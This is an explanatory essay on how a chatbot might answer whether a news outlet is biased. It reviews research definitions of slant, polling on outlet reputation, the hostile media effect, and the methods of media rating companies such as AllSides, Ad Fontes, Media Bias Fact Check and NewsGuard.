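# How an AI Should Answer Questions About Whether a News Outlet or Other Institution Is Biased

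## What it means to ask whether an institution is biased

Economists, political scientists and communication researchers have long studied media bias, and people now also ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini questions like "Is the New York Times biased?" They ask the same about the Wall Street Journal, the BBC, the Supreme Court and Wikipedia. People who ask this yes-or-no question want to know different things, so an answer that is right on one reading can be wrong on another.

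### What the word covers

Some users mean that the outlet prints falsehoods. This does happen. Jayson Blair, a reporter at the New York Times, fabricated material for news stories. In *A Measure of Media Bias*, a 2005 economics article on twenty American news outlets, Groseclose and Milyo count Blair among a few rare cases and add that such dishonesty often has no political direction.

They argue that a journalist far more often picks true facts that one side likes to mention. In March 2002 the New York Times reported that the US tax authority was auditing the working poor more often and people earning over $100,000 less often. The same month the Washington Times reported that Congress had set aside $304,000 to restore opera houses in three states, but left out how tiny a part of the federal budget that was. Both stories were accurate. Five centrist or right-leaning outlets in the sample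 reported none of the tax facts, and only the Washington Times reported the opera house funding.

Wording is a separate matter from selection. The Times story used "working poor" for anyone who claimed the earned income tax credit, a tax break for people on low pay. Democrats are more likely to use that phrase than Republicans. A paper that calls the tax on inherited estates a "death tax" is using a term that Republicans favor.

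A user may also suspect that a newspaper treats the parties unequally. *Remarks on Groseclose's Left Turn*, a response to a later book by Groseclose, proposes checking directly whether the newspaper puts bad economic news on the front page and good news deep inside, and whether the pattern changes with the party in the White House. Groseclose and Milyo noticed that the New York Times and CBS Evening News attached ideological labels to conservative policy groups more often than to liberal ones, while Fox News' *Special Report* tended to do the opposite.

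Finally, the user may be asking about the political leanings of the staff. Groseclose and Milyo cite a survey in which 7% of Washington correspondents had voted for George H. W. Bush in 1992, against 37% of the public. But a reporter's vote is weak evidence about the reporter's stories. Timothy Crouse, who wrote a book about the campaign press in 1973, thought that liberal reporters were harder on liberal candidates because they felt guilty about their sympathies. Groseclose and Milyo reply that in that case Fox News, with its conservative staff, should produce more liberal news than the New York Times. Their reply refutes the idea that reporters fully cancel or reverse their own leanings, but reporters may still correct for them in part.

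The choice among these meanings can favour a side. In *Thoughts on Groseclose book on media bias* (2011), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives his impression that Democratic reporters bias the news through the topics they choose, while Republican news organisations such as Fox News do it through open attacks. If this is roughly right, a chatbot that looks only for open attacks will find fault mainly with right-leaning outlets, and one that looks only at the choice of topics mainly with left-leaning ones.

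Most of what follows is about slant, which is a consistent lean in what an outlet reports or in the wording it uses. An outlet can be slanted without saying anything false.

### What a claim of bias has to specify

A claim that an outlet is slanted needs a baseline, a standard of unbiased coverage to measure it against. People seldom state theirs. Many have balance in mind, with equal room for good and bad news or for each side. Groseclose and Milyo show the problem with this standard through an imaginary newspaper that runs equal numbers of stories describing the economy under President Clinton as good and as bad. By the standard of balance, the paper is fair. But if the economy in those years was better than average, the coverage made it look worse than it was, and the paper leaned conservative. Groseclose and Milyo use the centre of political opinion in Congress as their own baseline,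 and other scholars dispute that choice too.

The claim must also specify a direction. Americans usually complain about left and right, but *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer 2005), an economic model of why papers slant, describes leans that fit neither. It predicts that local papers will support local sports teams. It also predicts that where nearly all readers share a belief, for instance about a foreign country, competing papers will all slant toward it. No domestic party has a reason to complain about that lean, so a chatbot trained mostly on partisan complaints may fail to identify it.

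A judgment about an outlet's bias also depends on which part of the outlet is being judged, because a newspaper's reporting and its opinion pages can differ sharply. Few people would deny that the Wall Street Journal's editorials are conservative. Yet when Groseclose and Milyo excluded editorials and measured only news, the Journal ranked as the most liberal of their twenty outlets. Whether or not one accepts that result, saying "the Journal leans right" leaves unclear which pages the speaker is judging.

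An institution's apparent bias can also depend on which subject you look at. Employees of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Groseclose and Milyo that its more conservative scholars tend to work on military studies, some of them secret, while its more liberal scholars tend to work on domestic ones. Journalists and politicians quote the domestic studies more, so the employees said RAND's work can look left-leaning from outside. Two people could disagree about RAND's politics and both be right if one knows its domestic research and the other its defence research.

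Finally, a question about whether an institution is biased needs to specify a period. Groseclose and Milyo's score for the New York Times is based on articles from July 2001 to the start of May 2002, and their score for CBS Evening News is based on broadcasts from 1990 to 2003. A chatbot that cites those scores in the present tense is presenting evidence about newsrooms a generation ago as if it described them today.

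With all of this included, "the Times is biased" might become "in 2001 and 2002, the news pages of the New York Times were politically closer to the average Democrat in Congress than to the centre, judged by the policy groups they cited". A reader can check that claim, reject its baseline or ask for newer data.

### Two definitions that can give opposite results

Even careful researchers disagree about what bias is. Groseclose and Milyo treat it as something like a taste, and write that their definition has "nothing to do with the honesty or accuracy" of the outlet. They estimate that the average New York Times article is ideologically similar to the average speech by Joe Lieberman, then a Democratic senator from Connecticut. Lieberman's voting record was to the left of those of Arlen Specter and Sam Nunn, which matched the centrist voter of the late 1990s. By their definition, the Times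 therefore has a liberal bias, but this does not show that it is inaccurate, just as Lieberman's votes do not show that he was less honest than Nunn.

Mullainathan and Shleifer define bias by the gap between the news and the facts. In their model, a newspaper receives some data, *d*, such as a new unemployment rate, and adds a slant, *s*, so the reader gets the news *n* = *d* + *s*. Bias is the average value of (*n* − *d*)², the squared distance between the news and the data. The baseline is the data, not the politicians of the day. Because the distance is squared, equal slants to the left and right count as equal bias.

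The newspaper in this model receives a string of facts, some favourable to a given view and some unfavourable, and slants its coverage by leaving some out, never by inventing any. Suppose there are ten facts about a policy, six of them favourable. A reader who sees all ten learns that 60% of the evidence is favourable. If the newspaper drops two unfavourable facts, the reader sees six out of eight, or 75%, though every word is still true. Mullainathan and Shleifer illustrate this with a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", reports 200,000 more people out of work, quotes a gloomy economist and omits the earlier rate. Another runs "Turnaround in Sight", reports that unemployment inched up by just 0.2 percentage points, quotes a cheerful market strategist and omits the level.

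The two definitions will agree on many stories, but Groseclose and Milyo describe in a footnote a case where they cannot. Suppose most of the facts about free trade imply that it is good, but liberals and moderates in Congress are convinced that it is bad, and so dwell in their speeches on facts about its problems. To be unbiased in Mullainathan and Shleifer's sense, a journalist must report more facts about the advantages of free trade, since there are more of them. To be unbiased in Groseclose and Milyo's sense, the same journalist must report more facts about the disadvantages, since the centre of Congress does. A newspaper that conveyed the evidence faithfully would therefore lean right by Groseclose and Milyo's measure. If moderates and conservatives shared a mistaken belief instead, an accurate newspaper would appear to lean left.

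Groseclose and Milyo call this difference semantic and suggest that readers who dislike their use of "bias" replace it with "slant". They grant that a journalist should perhaps aim at the full set of facts before aiming at the political centre, but they object to the factual definition on practical grounds, because nobody can list all the facts relevant to a story. Experts work at hundreds and perhaps thousands of think tanks, as well as in university departments, and there is no obvious point at which one becomes too obscure to count. It is even harder to judge the choice of stories. Conservative critics complain that the press neglects the problems of children whose parents both have careers, and liberal critics complain that it neglects corporate fraud, but no one knows what share of the news either subject should get.

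The practical objection is strong, and it explains why a researcher might measure distance from Congress instead of distance from the truth. But the difference is more than semantics for someone who asks a chatbot, because many people who hear that a newspaper is biased will take it as a warning about accuracy. A chatbot that reports a finding about political distance as "biased" tells them something the finding does not support. The better definition depends on what the user wants to do. Someone deciding whether to rely on an article about tariffs needs to know whether it left out important facts, while someone curious about which party's voters the paper will appeal to needs to know its political position.

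Mullainathan and Shleifer's model also gives a reason to name the direction of a slant rather than say only that every source has one. If two papers slant the same way, someone who reads both learns no more than they would from the less slanted one. If the papers slant in opposite directions, each prints what the other left out, and the reader can recover all the facts. This result depends on both papers omitting facts by similar rules, which real newspapers do only roughly, but a user who knows which way a paper slants can look for another that slants the opposite way.

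### How chatbots come to answer the question

Only a minority of people get news from chatbots, and the size of that minority depends on how pollsters ask. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) found that 10% of respondents worldwide use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call AI their main source. In the United States, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February, found that 13% get news from chatbots. Six in ten read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, so many people see AI-written answers without opening a chatbot. Fewer people say they rely on AI for news. In a May Gallup poll, reported in Semafor's *Americans aren’t using AI for news, poll finds* (2026), 7% of US adults said they do so "a great deal" or "a fair amount",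 and 57% said they do not use AI for news at all. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) found that 8% consult chatbots about the 2026 elections.

The use of AI to find information of every kind is growing fast. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that 38% of people across nine countries had used it this way in the past week, up from 24% in 2025.

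The figure closest to this question comes from the Reuters Institute, which found that a third of people who use chatbots for news, or about one in thirty of all respondents, ask them to assess how reliable a news source is. Reliability differs from slant, but a user who asks about one may well have the other in mind. This use ranks high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. Use of chatbots for news is also above average among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or very far to the right (15%). Fewer than half of users say they always or often click through to the original source, so many of them will probably read only the chatbot's wording on the matter.

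Several steps produce that wording. A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that developers train on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. That text presumably contains many more complaints about the New York Times than counts of whom it cites, so prediction alone would tend to reproduce the paper's reputation, meaning what some or all of the public commonly says or believes about it. Developers then train the model further on answers that human raters or other models preferred, which teaches it to hedge if the raters reward caution or to take a position if they reward directness. Many chatbots also search the web before replying and write from the pages they retrieve, so the answer can depend on which pages the search engine ranks first. A model can weigh evidence if the relevant studies are in its training text or search results, but none of these steps guarantees that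 it will.

When a user asks whether a newspaper is biased, a chatbot can give four kinds of answer. It can report the paper's reputation. It can pass on expert ratings, the scores for bias or reliability that trained raters, rating companies and scholars give to outlets. It can cite measurements of slant, such as counts of the groups a paper quotes or the phrases it favours. Or it can set out the competing views without giving a verdict on whether the paper leans in a given direction.

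Any of these can be well or badly calibrated. A statement is well calibrated if the confidence it expresses matches how often such statements turn out to be right. When a good weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about seven such days in ten. Suppose a chatbot says that some outlets "probably" lean left and others "probably" lean right. It is calibrated if about the same share of judgments in each group turns out to be right, and if that share fits the word "probably". Nobody can check whether the judgments are right until the chatbot states its baseline.

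## Answering with the outlet's reputation

When someone asks whether the New York Times is biased, a chatbot can reply that the paper "is widely seen as left-leaning". That sentence describes what people think of the Times and leaves open whether they are right.

### The case for reporting reputation

Anyone can check a statement about an outlet's reputation against a poll. In May, YouGov asked 2,102 US adult citizens whether each of 21 news sources was liberal, moderate, conservative or non-political (*Trust in Media 2026*, 2026). Respondents were most likely to call CNN, MS NOW (formerly MSNBC) and the New York Times more liberal than conservative, and Fox News and Breitbart had the most conservative scores. A chatbot that cites this poll can say who held the view, when they held it and where the user can look it up. It does not have to choose a baseline, because each respondent has already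 used one.

Reporting an outlet's reputation also means the chatbot doesn't have to judge whether the outlet is biased. Millions of people ask the same few chatbots, so a wrong judgment from one of them could harm a newspaper far more than a columnist's mistake could. A chatbot that reports only what the public thinks can apply the same rule to Fox News and CNN.

Common opinion may also be good evidence. Someone who has read a newspaper for ten years has seen far more of it than the ten months of New York Times articles in Groseclose and Milyo's sample. Suppose each reader's impression equals the paper's true slant plus an independent personal error. The typical error in the average of *n* impressions is then 1/√*n* of the typical error in a single one, or about 1/46 for 2,102 people. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everybody shares, so the argument works only if people form their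 impressions separately and from the paper itself.

Some evidence suggests that readers can recognise a political lean. For Media Bias Research's *Do You Think It's Biased?*, 663 Americans each answered 48 questions about one of 190 articles. People who read the same article agreed strongly about its political ideology, and their answers matched outside ratings. They agreed somewhat less about whether it was biased. The result is tentative because each article had only three or four readers, but it suggests that it is safer to report that an outlet is "widely seen as left-leaning" than that it is "widely seen as biased".

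An early test shows how a chatbot can use reputation badly. In July 2023 the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, asked ChatGPT to rate the credibility of R Street's website from 0 to 1. Eastwood, in *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility*, reports that ChatGPT gave it 0.8 to 0.9, "based on its reputation as a respected think tank". ChatGPT gave the same range to the right-leaning Cato Institute and Heritage Foundation and the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Southern Poverty Law Center. The Brookings Institution, founded in 1916, got 0.9 to 1.0, and Eastwood suspects that ChatGPT favoured older organisations. R Street got different numbers when it repeated the test on August 1.

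ChatGPT did not say who respected R Street, or how it knew. The Heritage Foundation has openly questioned the reliability of the Southern Poverty Law Center, but a user could not learn of that dispute from the two identical scores. ChatGPT has run on many newer models since, but any chatbot that mentions a reputation without saying who holds that opinion makes the same mistake.

### One outlet, two reputations

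American news outlets often have opposite reputations among Democrats and Republicans. In March 2025 Pew Research Center asked 9,482 adults about 30 news sources. For each source they had heard of, respondents could say they trusted it, distrusted it or neither. *The Political Gap in Americans' News Sources* (Shearer, Eddy and colleagues, 2025), which counts people who lean toward a party among its supporters, reports that 58% of Democrats trusted CNN and 14% distrusted it, while 21% of Republicans trusted it and 58% distrusted it. For Fox News, 56% of Republicans trusted it and 64% of Democrats distrusted it. YouGov's 2026 poll also found the widest partisan gaps for these two networks. The parties were 85 points apart on each in net trust, which is the share of people who call an outlet trustworthy minus the share who call it untrustworthy.

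Few outlets have a good reputation with supporters of both parties. The Associated Press (2025) noted that Forbes and the Wall Street Journal were the only two of Pew's 30 sources that both groups were more likely to trust than distrust. YouGov asked a different question and found 10 such outlets out of 48, many of them known for financial news.

A chatbot can mislead people by accurately reporting only part of these polls. More Republicans trust CNN (21%) than trust the Tucker Carlson Network (14%), but far more also distrust CNN (58% against 6%), and far fewer have heard of the Tucker Carlson Network. The trust figures alone would suggest that Republicans think better of CNN.

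Reputations also change quickly. Democrats' net trust in CBS fell by 32 points in the year to May 2026. Newsroom America's *Trust in US news falls to all-time low* (2026), an account of the Reuters Institute's annual survey, puts trust in CBS News among all Americans at 38%, down 10 points. It also describes the network's new owners and editors as supportive of the Trump administration. A model trained mostly on older text would probably describe the reputation CBS had before they arrived.

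Polls about the press in general are a poor substitute for polls about a named outlet. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans who generally distrust national news organizations still express trust* (2025) found that many people who distrust national news organisations as a group trust particular ones. The general polls do not even agree on whether trust is rising:

- In September 2026, 62% of adults had at least some trust in information from national news organisations, up from 56% a year earlier, according to Eddy (2026), in *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*.
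- Gallup asked that month about "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in mass media, and 33% reported it, up from 28%. Fischer (2026), in *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback*, reports that the Republican figure jumped from 8% to 22% while the Democratic one slipped from 51% to 50%.
- In the Reuters Institute's survey, 25% said they trust news most of the time, a record low and five points down in a year. The figure was 32% on the left and 15% on the right.

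Polls about trust also don't measure slant. If the user wants to know which way an outlet leans, YouGov's question about ideology is more relevant.

Many people who hold an opinion of an outlet seldom use it. In Pew's survey, 58% of Republicans distrusted CNN but only 20% regularly got news from it, so at least 38% distrusted it without being regular users. By the same subtraction, at least 46% of Democrats distrusted Fox News without regularly getting news there. Some of these people may have watched, disliked what they saw and stopped, but others must be relying on what they have heard. YouGov's *Trust in Media 2025* (2025) found that Fox Business had net trust of +77 among its users and +2 among everyone else.

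An outlet's reputation can also sustain itself, because people who expect a slant from CNN or Fox News are more likely to find one. In *Issue Bias*, Baum and Gussin (2005) found that people perceived bias based on the outlet named on a news report, even when the content came from a different outlet.

### The hostile media effect

In a psychology experiment at Stanford University, people on both sides of a conflict watched the same programmes. Any disagreement about the coverage therefore couldn't be due to watching different programmes, as it might be when Democrats and Republicans disagree about the news.

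In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. Journalists on American television asked how far Israel was responsible. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) reports how 144 students judged the coverage. Of these, 68 called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab and 49 neutral or mixed. They all watched the same six news segments from ABC, CBS and NBC, 36 minutes in total, and rated them from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in favour of Israel), with 5 meaning fair. The average rating was 2.9 among pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among pro-Arab students and 3.8 among neutral students.

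Researchers call this the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans on both sides to see the same coverage as biased against them. The Stanford students disagreed partly about what they had just watched. Pro-Arab students reported that 42% of the references to Israel were favourable and 26% unfavourable, while pro-Israeli students reported 16% and 57%. Each group also feared the coverage would hurt its own side. Pro-Israeli students thought 68% of neutral viewers would become more negative toward Israel, while pro-Arab students thought only 37% would.

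But even after Vallone and colleagues adjusted statistically for these different impressions of the content, the groups still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair. People who are sure that most of the evidence supports their side will see an even split as a distortion. Lee Ross, one of the experimenters, explained to the Washington Post that if one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will think someone who calls it grey is biased.

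Polling only the well informed would not help. Students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about the conflict saw more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 in the pro-Israeli group and 0.41 in the pro-Arab group. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know more can think of more facts the journalists left out.

The effect does not always appear. In a telephone survey of 160 registered voters just before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues found that 66% considered the media fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias, apparently because few still felt strongly.

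Eveland and Shah (2003), in *The Impact of Individual and Interpersonal Factors on Perceived News Media Bias*, report that Richard Perloff essentially replicated the original finding in 1989 with similar material, and that most later studies agreed. They add that partisans see opposite biases in articles that researchers wrote to be neutral, even though non-partisans generally consider those articles neutral. The Washington Post notes that openly partisan sources usually draw fewer charges of bias than sources that try to be balanced. A chatbot that judged outlets by the number of complaints could therefore rate a balanced broadcaster as more biased than a propagandist.

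### Whether perceptions reveal slant

Polls about perceived bias may reveal something about the news itself. Groseclose and Milyo cite a 2004 book by James Hamilton, who analysed Pew surveys. In those surveys, conservatives tended to see a liberal bias and liberals a conservative one, as the hostile media effect would predict, but conservatives saw bias more often. Hamilton argues that people are more likely to perceive bias the further the news is from their own position. If so, the news was further from conservatives than from liberals, which Groseclose and Milyo take as evidence of a liberal bias.

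An older Pew Research Center election survey shows a similar imbalance. A plurality of 48% saw no partisan bias in coverage of the presidential race, but those who saw a great deal of political bias named a Democratic bias more often than a Republican one, by 34% to 16%. The imbalance persists in YouGov's 2026 survey of trust, in which more Democrats trusted than distrusted 42 of the 48 outlets, while more Republicans trusted than distrusted only 15.

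Hamilton's argument shows only that the news is to the left of the midpoint between the average conservative and the average liberal, which need not be the political centre. If the average conservative is at *c* on a scale from 0 (conservative) to 100 (liberal), the average liberal is at *l* and the news is between them at *m*, then conservatives are further from the news when *m* − *c* is greater than *l* − *m*, or when *m* is greater than (*c* + *l*)/2. If conservatives are at 10 and liberals at 70, the midpoint is 40. An outlet at 45 would be slightly conservative, since the centre of the scale is 50, but conservatives would still complain about it more than liberals. If liberals were the group further from the centre, treating the midpoint as the centre would make a slightly liberal outlet look conservative.

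The Stanford ratings show how easily one could misread such evidence. The pro-Israeli students' average was 2.1 points from "fair" and the pro-Arab students' was 1.7, so by Hamilton's reasoning the coverage leaned slightly against Israel. The neutral students' average of 3.8 also suggests this. But Vallone and colleagues warn against this conclusion, because American opinion generally favoured Israel and students who called themselves neutral may have shared that sympathy without realising it. The neutral students who knew more about the conflict gave ratings about midway between those of the two partisan groups.

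Hamilton's argument also assumes that liberals and conservatives react equally to a given distance. They may not if one side hears far more often that the press is against it. Watts, Domke and colleagues (1999) investigated this possibility in *Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns*. The share of Americans who saw a liberal bias in election coverage rose from 12% in January 1988 to 43% in November 1996. Across the 1988, 1992 and 1996 campaigns, the growing number of news stories about media bias explained this rise, but the tone of journalists' coverage of each candidate did not. The accusations in those stories came mainly from conservative politicians and commentators.

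Accusations of bias don't always point to bad coverage. In *The politics of conservative elites and the "liberal media" argument*, Domke et al. (1999) found that the accusations were at least partly strategic. In the same three campaigns, charges of liberal bias were more likely to appear when journalists were covering Republican candidates relatively favourably.

Three elections are a small sample, and many other things changed between 1988 and 1996. Experiments can separate the effect of an accusation from the effect of the coverage. *Politicians and the News Media* (2010) describes two experiments on how politicians' attacks raise perceptions of bias. All participants read news articles about elected officials, but only some also read an attack on the source. Some of these attacks alleged a liberal bias, and others a conservative one.

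Conversation can spread such accusations. Eveland and Shah surveyed a national panel in 1999 and 2000 and found that people who talked more with others who shared their politics saw more bias against their own views. The total amount of political talk made no difference. The link was stronger among Republicans, which Eveland and Shah had expected because claims of liberal bias were common in the news. Because these impressions are not independent, averaging them will not remove the error they share.

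Liberals criticise the press too, but *Objectivity & Balance* describes them as slower to take up media criticism and more concerned with who owns the media and with the under-representation of women, minorities and public interest groups. A poll limited to whether an outlet is liberal or conservative may miss these complaints. If so, the side that popularised its accusation earlier has more influence on the outlet's reputation, whether or not its case is better.

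Hamilton could still be right. Watts and colleagues explain why perceptions of liberal bias rose, while Hamilton tries to infer which way the news actually leaned. A press that leaned left by the same amount in 1988 and 1996 would fit both findings. Watts and colleagues measured how favourably journalists treated candidates, but an outlet can treat candidates equally and still lean through its choice of topics. Accusations of bias may also spread more easily when viewers find them plausible.

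Recent events do not settle the matter either. Democrats lost trust in CBS after its leadership changed, perhaps because they noticed a change in the news or perhaps because they had read about the new owners. According to the Reuters Institute, President Trump ordered federal agencies in May 2025 to stop funding NPR and PBS over what he called "left-wing propaganda". Yet NPR was the only US outlet in the Institute's 2026 survey to see a slight rise in trust, to 44%. A president's accusation evidently does not always lower overall trust in an outlet, though this one may have widened the gap between the parties.

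Comparing one party's trust in different outlets is probably more informative than comparing the two parties' trust in the same outlet. The accusations that Watts and colleagues studied were aimed at the whole news industry, so they should lower Republicans' opinion of most mainstream outlets. They cannot easily explain why Republicans on balance trust the Wall Street Journal and distrust CNN. Some difference between the two outlets must contribute, although it could be the Journal's conservative opinion pages rather than its news.

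### When the common view is wrong

The main objection to answering with reputation is that the user asked about the newspaper, not what the public thinks of it. An accurate report of public opinion can still pass on a false belief. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, an essay on how to evaluate AI systems, imagines a chatbot of 1543 that has learned mostly from church texts. When a user asks whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun, the chatbot says no, because the Pope disagrees. The chatbot believes its answer, so it is being honest, but it has not weighed the astronomical observations. If it had replied that Copernicus "is widely seen as mistaken", that would have been true but would not have brought the user any closer to the right answer.

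A defender of answering with reputation can reply that the problem is the word "widely", which leaves out who holds the view. Instead of "CNN is widely distrusted", an AI could write "in March 2025, 58% of Republicans distrusted CNN and 58% of Democrats trusted it". A reader can then see that the parties disagree, and can allow for the hostile media effect. If one party is mistaken about the network, this wording attributes the mistaken belief to that party instead of presenting it as common knowledge.

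The Stanford experiment does not show that an outlet must be fair if both sides complain about it, though reporting by group can tempt people to infer this. Strong partisans on both sides would probably also complain about an outlet with a moderate lean, as long as its position fell between theirs. A breakdown by party also cannot reveal an error that both parties share, such as a mistaken belief about a foreign country.

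## Answering with expert ratings

A chatbot can also report how professional media raters have scored the New York Times. Four American organisations publish such ratings. AllSides rates political lean, NewsGuard rates reliability, and Ad Fontes Media and Media Bias Fact Check rate both.

### The case for deferring to raters

Raters read an outlet before they judge it, whereas people who answer a poll rely on memory, and many of them seldom use the outlet. In *Content Analysis Methodology Paper*, the July 2026 account of how Ad Fontes works, Otero, Heldebrandt and colleagues add that small outlets are hard to poll about because few people know them. YouGov's 2026 poll covered 48 outlets, while Ad Fontes has fully rated 4,770 websites, podcasts and programmes.

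Published criteria let users see exactly where they disagree with a rating, which they can't do with an outlet's reputation. Media Bias Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the weight of every component, so someone who thinks economic views should count for less than 35% of a bias score can object to that specific weight.

Outlets can also respond to expert ratings. According to NewsGuard's *Why Should You Trust Us?*, the company's journalists try to reach an outlet's editor before they write anything negative, and they publish the reply. A chatbot gives its own judgment in a private conversation, where the outlet can't see or dispute it.

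An AI should use the word "expert" carefully, though, because the analysts at Ad Fontes are practised readers who apply a common set of rules, rather than scholars of media bias. Vanessa Otero, who founded the company, was a patent lawyer when she drew her first chart of the media as a hobby in 2016. The company now has 40 active analysts, who train for 30 to 35 hours before their scores count. Their most common backgrounds are journalism, teaching and librarianship.

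### How the raters produce a score

| Rater | Who scores the outlet | Political lean | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides | Six reviewers: two left, two centre, two right | −6 (left) to +6 (right) | Not rated |
| Ad Fontes Media | Three analysts per article: one left, one centre, one right | −42 (left) to +42 (right) | 0 (worst) to 64 (best) |
| Media Bias Fact Check | Contributors, with one editor making the final decision | −10 (left) to +10 (right) | 0 (best) to 10 (worst) |
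| NewsGuard | Journalists and editors | Not rated | 0 (worst) to 100 (best) |

AllSides uses several methods, and the table describes the newest. Staff collect material from an outlet's homepage over several days and draw 15 headlines and 7 full articles at random (AllSides, 2026). Reviewers score the items independently, and AllSides averages their scores, giving articles more weight than headlines. It also runs blind surveys, in which members of the public rate content without knowing which outlet published it. To set a final rating, AllSides considers the results of every method it has applied to the outlet, along with community feedback and data from academics and other groups. Some outlets have had only a quick review by one person, so AllSides publishes a confidence level with each rating. It lowers that level when the results of one method strongly contradict the others. A chatbot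 that quotes the rating should also quote the confidence level.

At Ad Fontes, the three analysts usually read the same article during a video call. Each scores it alone, and a facilitator displays all the scores. If the scores fall within an eight-point range on both scales, the company averages them. If they don't, the analysts explain their reasoning and may change their scores. If they still disagree, the article goes to a second panel. An outlet needs at least 15 rated articles to get a score, and staff pick prominent ones because many publishers promote their most opinionated work. The score therefore describes what readers are likely to see, which may be more partisan than most of what the outlet publishes.

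Media Bias Fact Check reads at least 10 headlines and 5 news stories from an outlet, then scores its economic ideology (35% of the total), its social values (35%), the balance of its news reporting (15%) and its editorials (15%). In the site's example, an outlet scores −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0 on these components. Its total is 0.35 × (−2.5) + 0.35 × (−7.5) + 0.15 × (−5) + 0.15 × 0 = −4.25, which the site rates "Left-Center".

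A NewsGuard journalist checks a site against nine pass-or-fail criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* assigns 22 of the 100 points to avoiding a significant level of false or egregiously misleading content, and 18 to gathering and presenting information responsibly. The other criteria cover corrections, the separation of news from opinion, headlines, and disclosures about owners, advertising, editors and authors. A site that failed only the two largest criteria would score 60, which NewsGuard labels "Credible with Exceptions". A user who saw only that label would not guess that the site regularly misleads its readers.

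The raters also use different baselines. Ad Fontes compares content with the positions of current US politicians, and the median leaders of each major party mark the line between its "strong" and "hyper-partisan" categories. If those leaders' positions shift, the proper score for an unchanged article can change. Media Bias Fact Check uses written descriptions of ideologies, so zero on its economic scale means support for a mixed economy with no consistent preference for more or less intervention. AllSides relies on the perceptions of reviewers with different politics.

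Ratings can change abruptly. When AllSides first used its new method, in December 2025, it moved The Bulwark from "Lean Right" to "Left", with a score of −3.57. Conservative opponents of Donald Trump founded the site, but all six reviewers, including the two on the right, placed it on the left. The articles that reviewers cited as left-leaning attacked Trump or his policies. If opposing Trump is enough to make a site left-wing, a conservative critic of his will be rated left-wing regardless of their views on taxes or abortion. Media Bias Fact Check, which uses its own weights, could rate the same site differently. A chatbot that had learned the old AllSides label would now wrongly report that AllSides places The Bulwark on the right.

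The other companies' older ratings have a similar problem. Ad Fontes updates scores for popular outlets more often than for obscure ones and is phasing out scores more than five years old. Media Bias Fact Check changed its scoring system in January 2025 but applies the new one only to outlets it has reviewed since then, so two ratings on its site may be based on different methods.

### Reliability and political lean

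People easily confuse the two kinds of rating. The Columbia Journalism Review described NewsGuard as a company that rates outlets on bias, although NewsGuard does not score the opinions an outlet expresses. A newspaper's NewsGuard score is not evidence of whether it is politically neutral or which way it leans.

NewsGuard's ratings still depend partly on judgments about slant. A site can lose 12.5 points for advancing an undisclosed point of view through clearly one-sided story selection. An openly socialist or conservative magazine can pass this test. A newspaper that presents itself as neutral passes only if NewsGuard's staff conclude that its choice of stories isn't clearly one-sided, which is what critics of the mainstream press dispute.

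Media Bias Fact Check's reliability labels can also mislead because someone told that a site has "mixed factual reporting" would assume that it publishes false claims, when the rating may rest on other faults. It rates the factual reporting of LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence, as "Mixed", yet Media Bias Fact Check's *LessWrong* lists no failed fact checks. Failed checks make up 40% of the factual score, sourcing 25%, transparency 25% and one-sidedness 10%. LessWrong scores 4.7 out of 10, where 10 is worst, so with a zero for failed checks it must average about 7.8 on the rest. The stated reasons are poor sourcing and writers who don't use their real names, which are fair things to warn a reader about.

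The same organisation also gives each outlet a "credibility" rating, which mixes accuracy with politics. An outlet earns three points for "High" factual reporting, plus three if it is "Least Biased" but only one if it is "Left" or "Right". A new, little-read site with a "High" factual rating would therefore get six points and "High Credibility" if it were centrist, but four points and "Medium Credibility" if it were partisan. The penalty is the same for left and right, but a chatbot that used the rating as evidence of accuracy would be marking down partisan outlets for their opinions.

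Ad Fontes Media gives its badge for reliable news sources only to outlets with a reliability score of at least 36 and a bias score of less than 12 in either direction, according to its *Certified Reliable News Sources*. A partisan magazine could therefore fail to qualify because of its bias score, even if it checked every fact.

A score near the middle can also mean several things. Otero and colleagues explain that content may land there because it is centrist, balances two partisan sides, sticks to facts, or isn't about politics. In 2023 *The Joe Rogan Experience*, a popular podcast, averaged near the centre even though some episodes had a strong or hyper-partisan bias to the right and others to the left. Poynter (2023), the website of a journalism institute, reports that the Wall Street Journal was rated slightly further right than the podcast but much more reliable.

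### One newspaper, several ratings

Raters can place the same newspaper differently without contradicting each other, as they do with the Wall Street Journal. Otero and colleagues write that the Journal skews right and the New York Times skews left, in both cases largely because of their opinion sections. AllSides rates the Journal's news separately from its opinion pages, and its 2023 chart listed the news as centre. NewsGuard doesn't rate the paper's lean.

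Part of the gap between Ad Fontes and AllSides comes from how Ad Fontes averages its scores. It gives articles more weight the further their bias scores are from zero, using a formula it keeps secret. Suppose a paper publishes six news stories that score 0 and four opinion pieces that score +20. The plain average is +8. If each opinion piece counted double, the same articles would average about +11.

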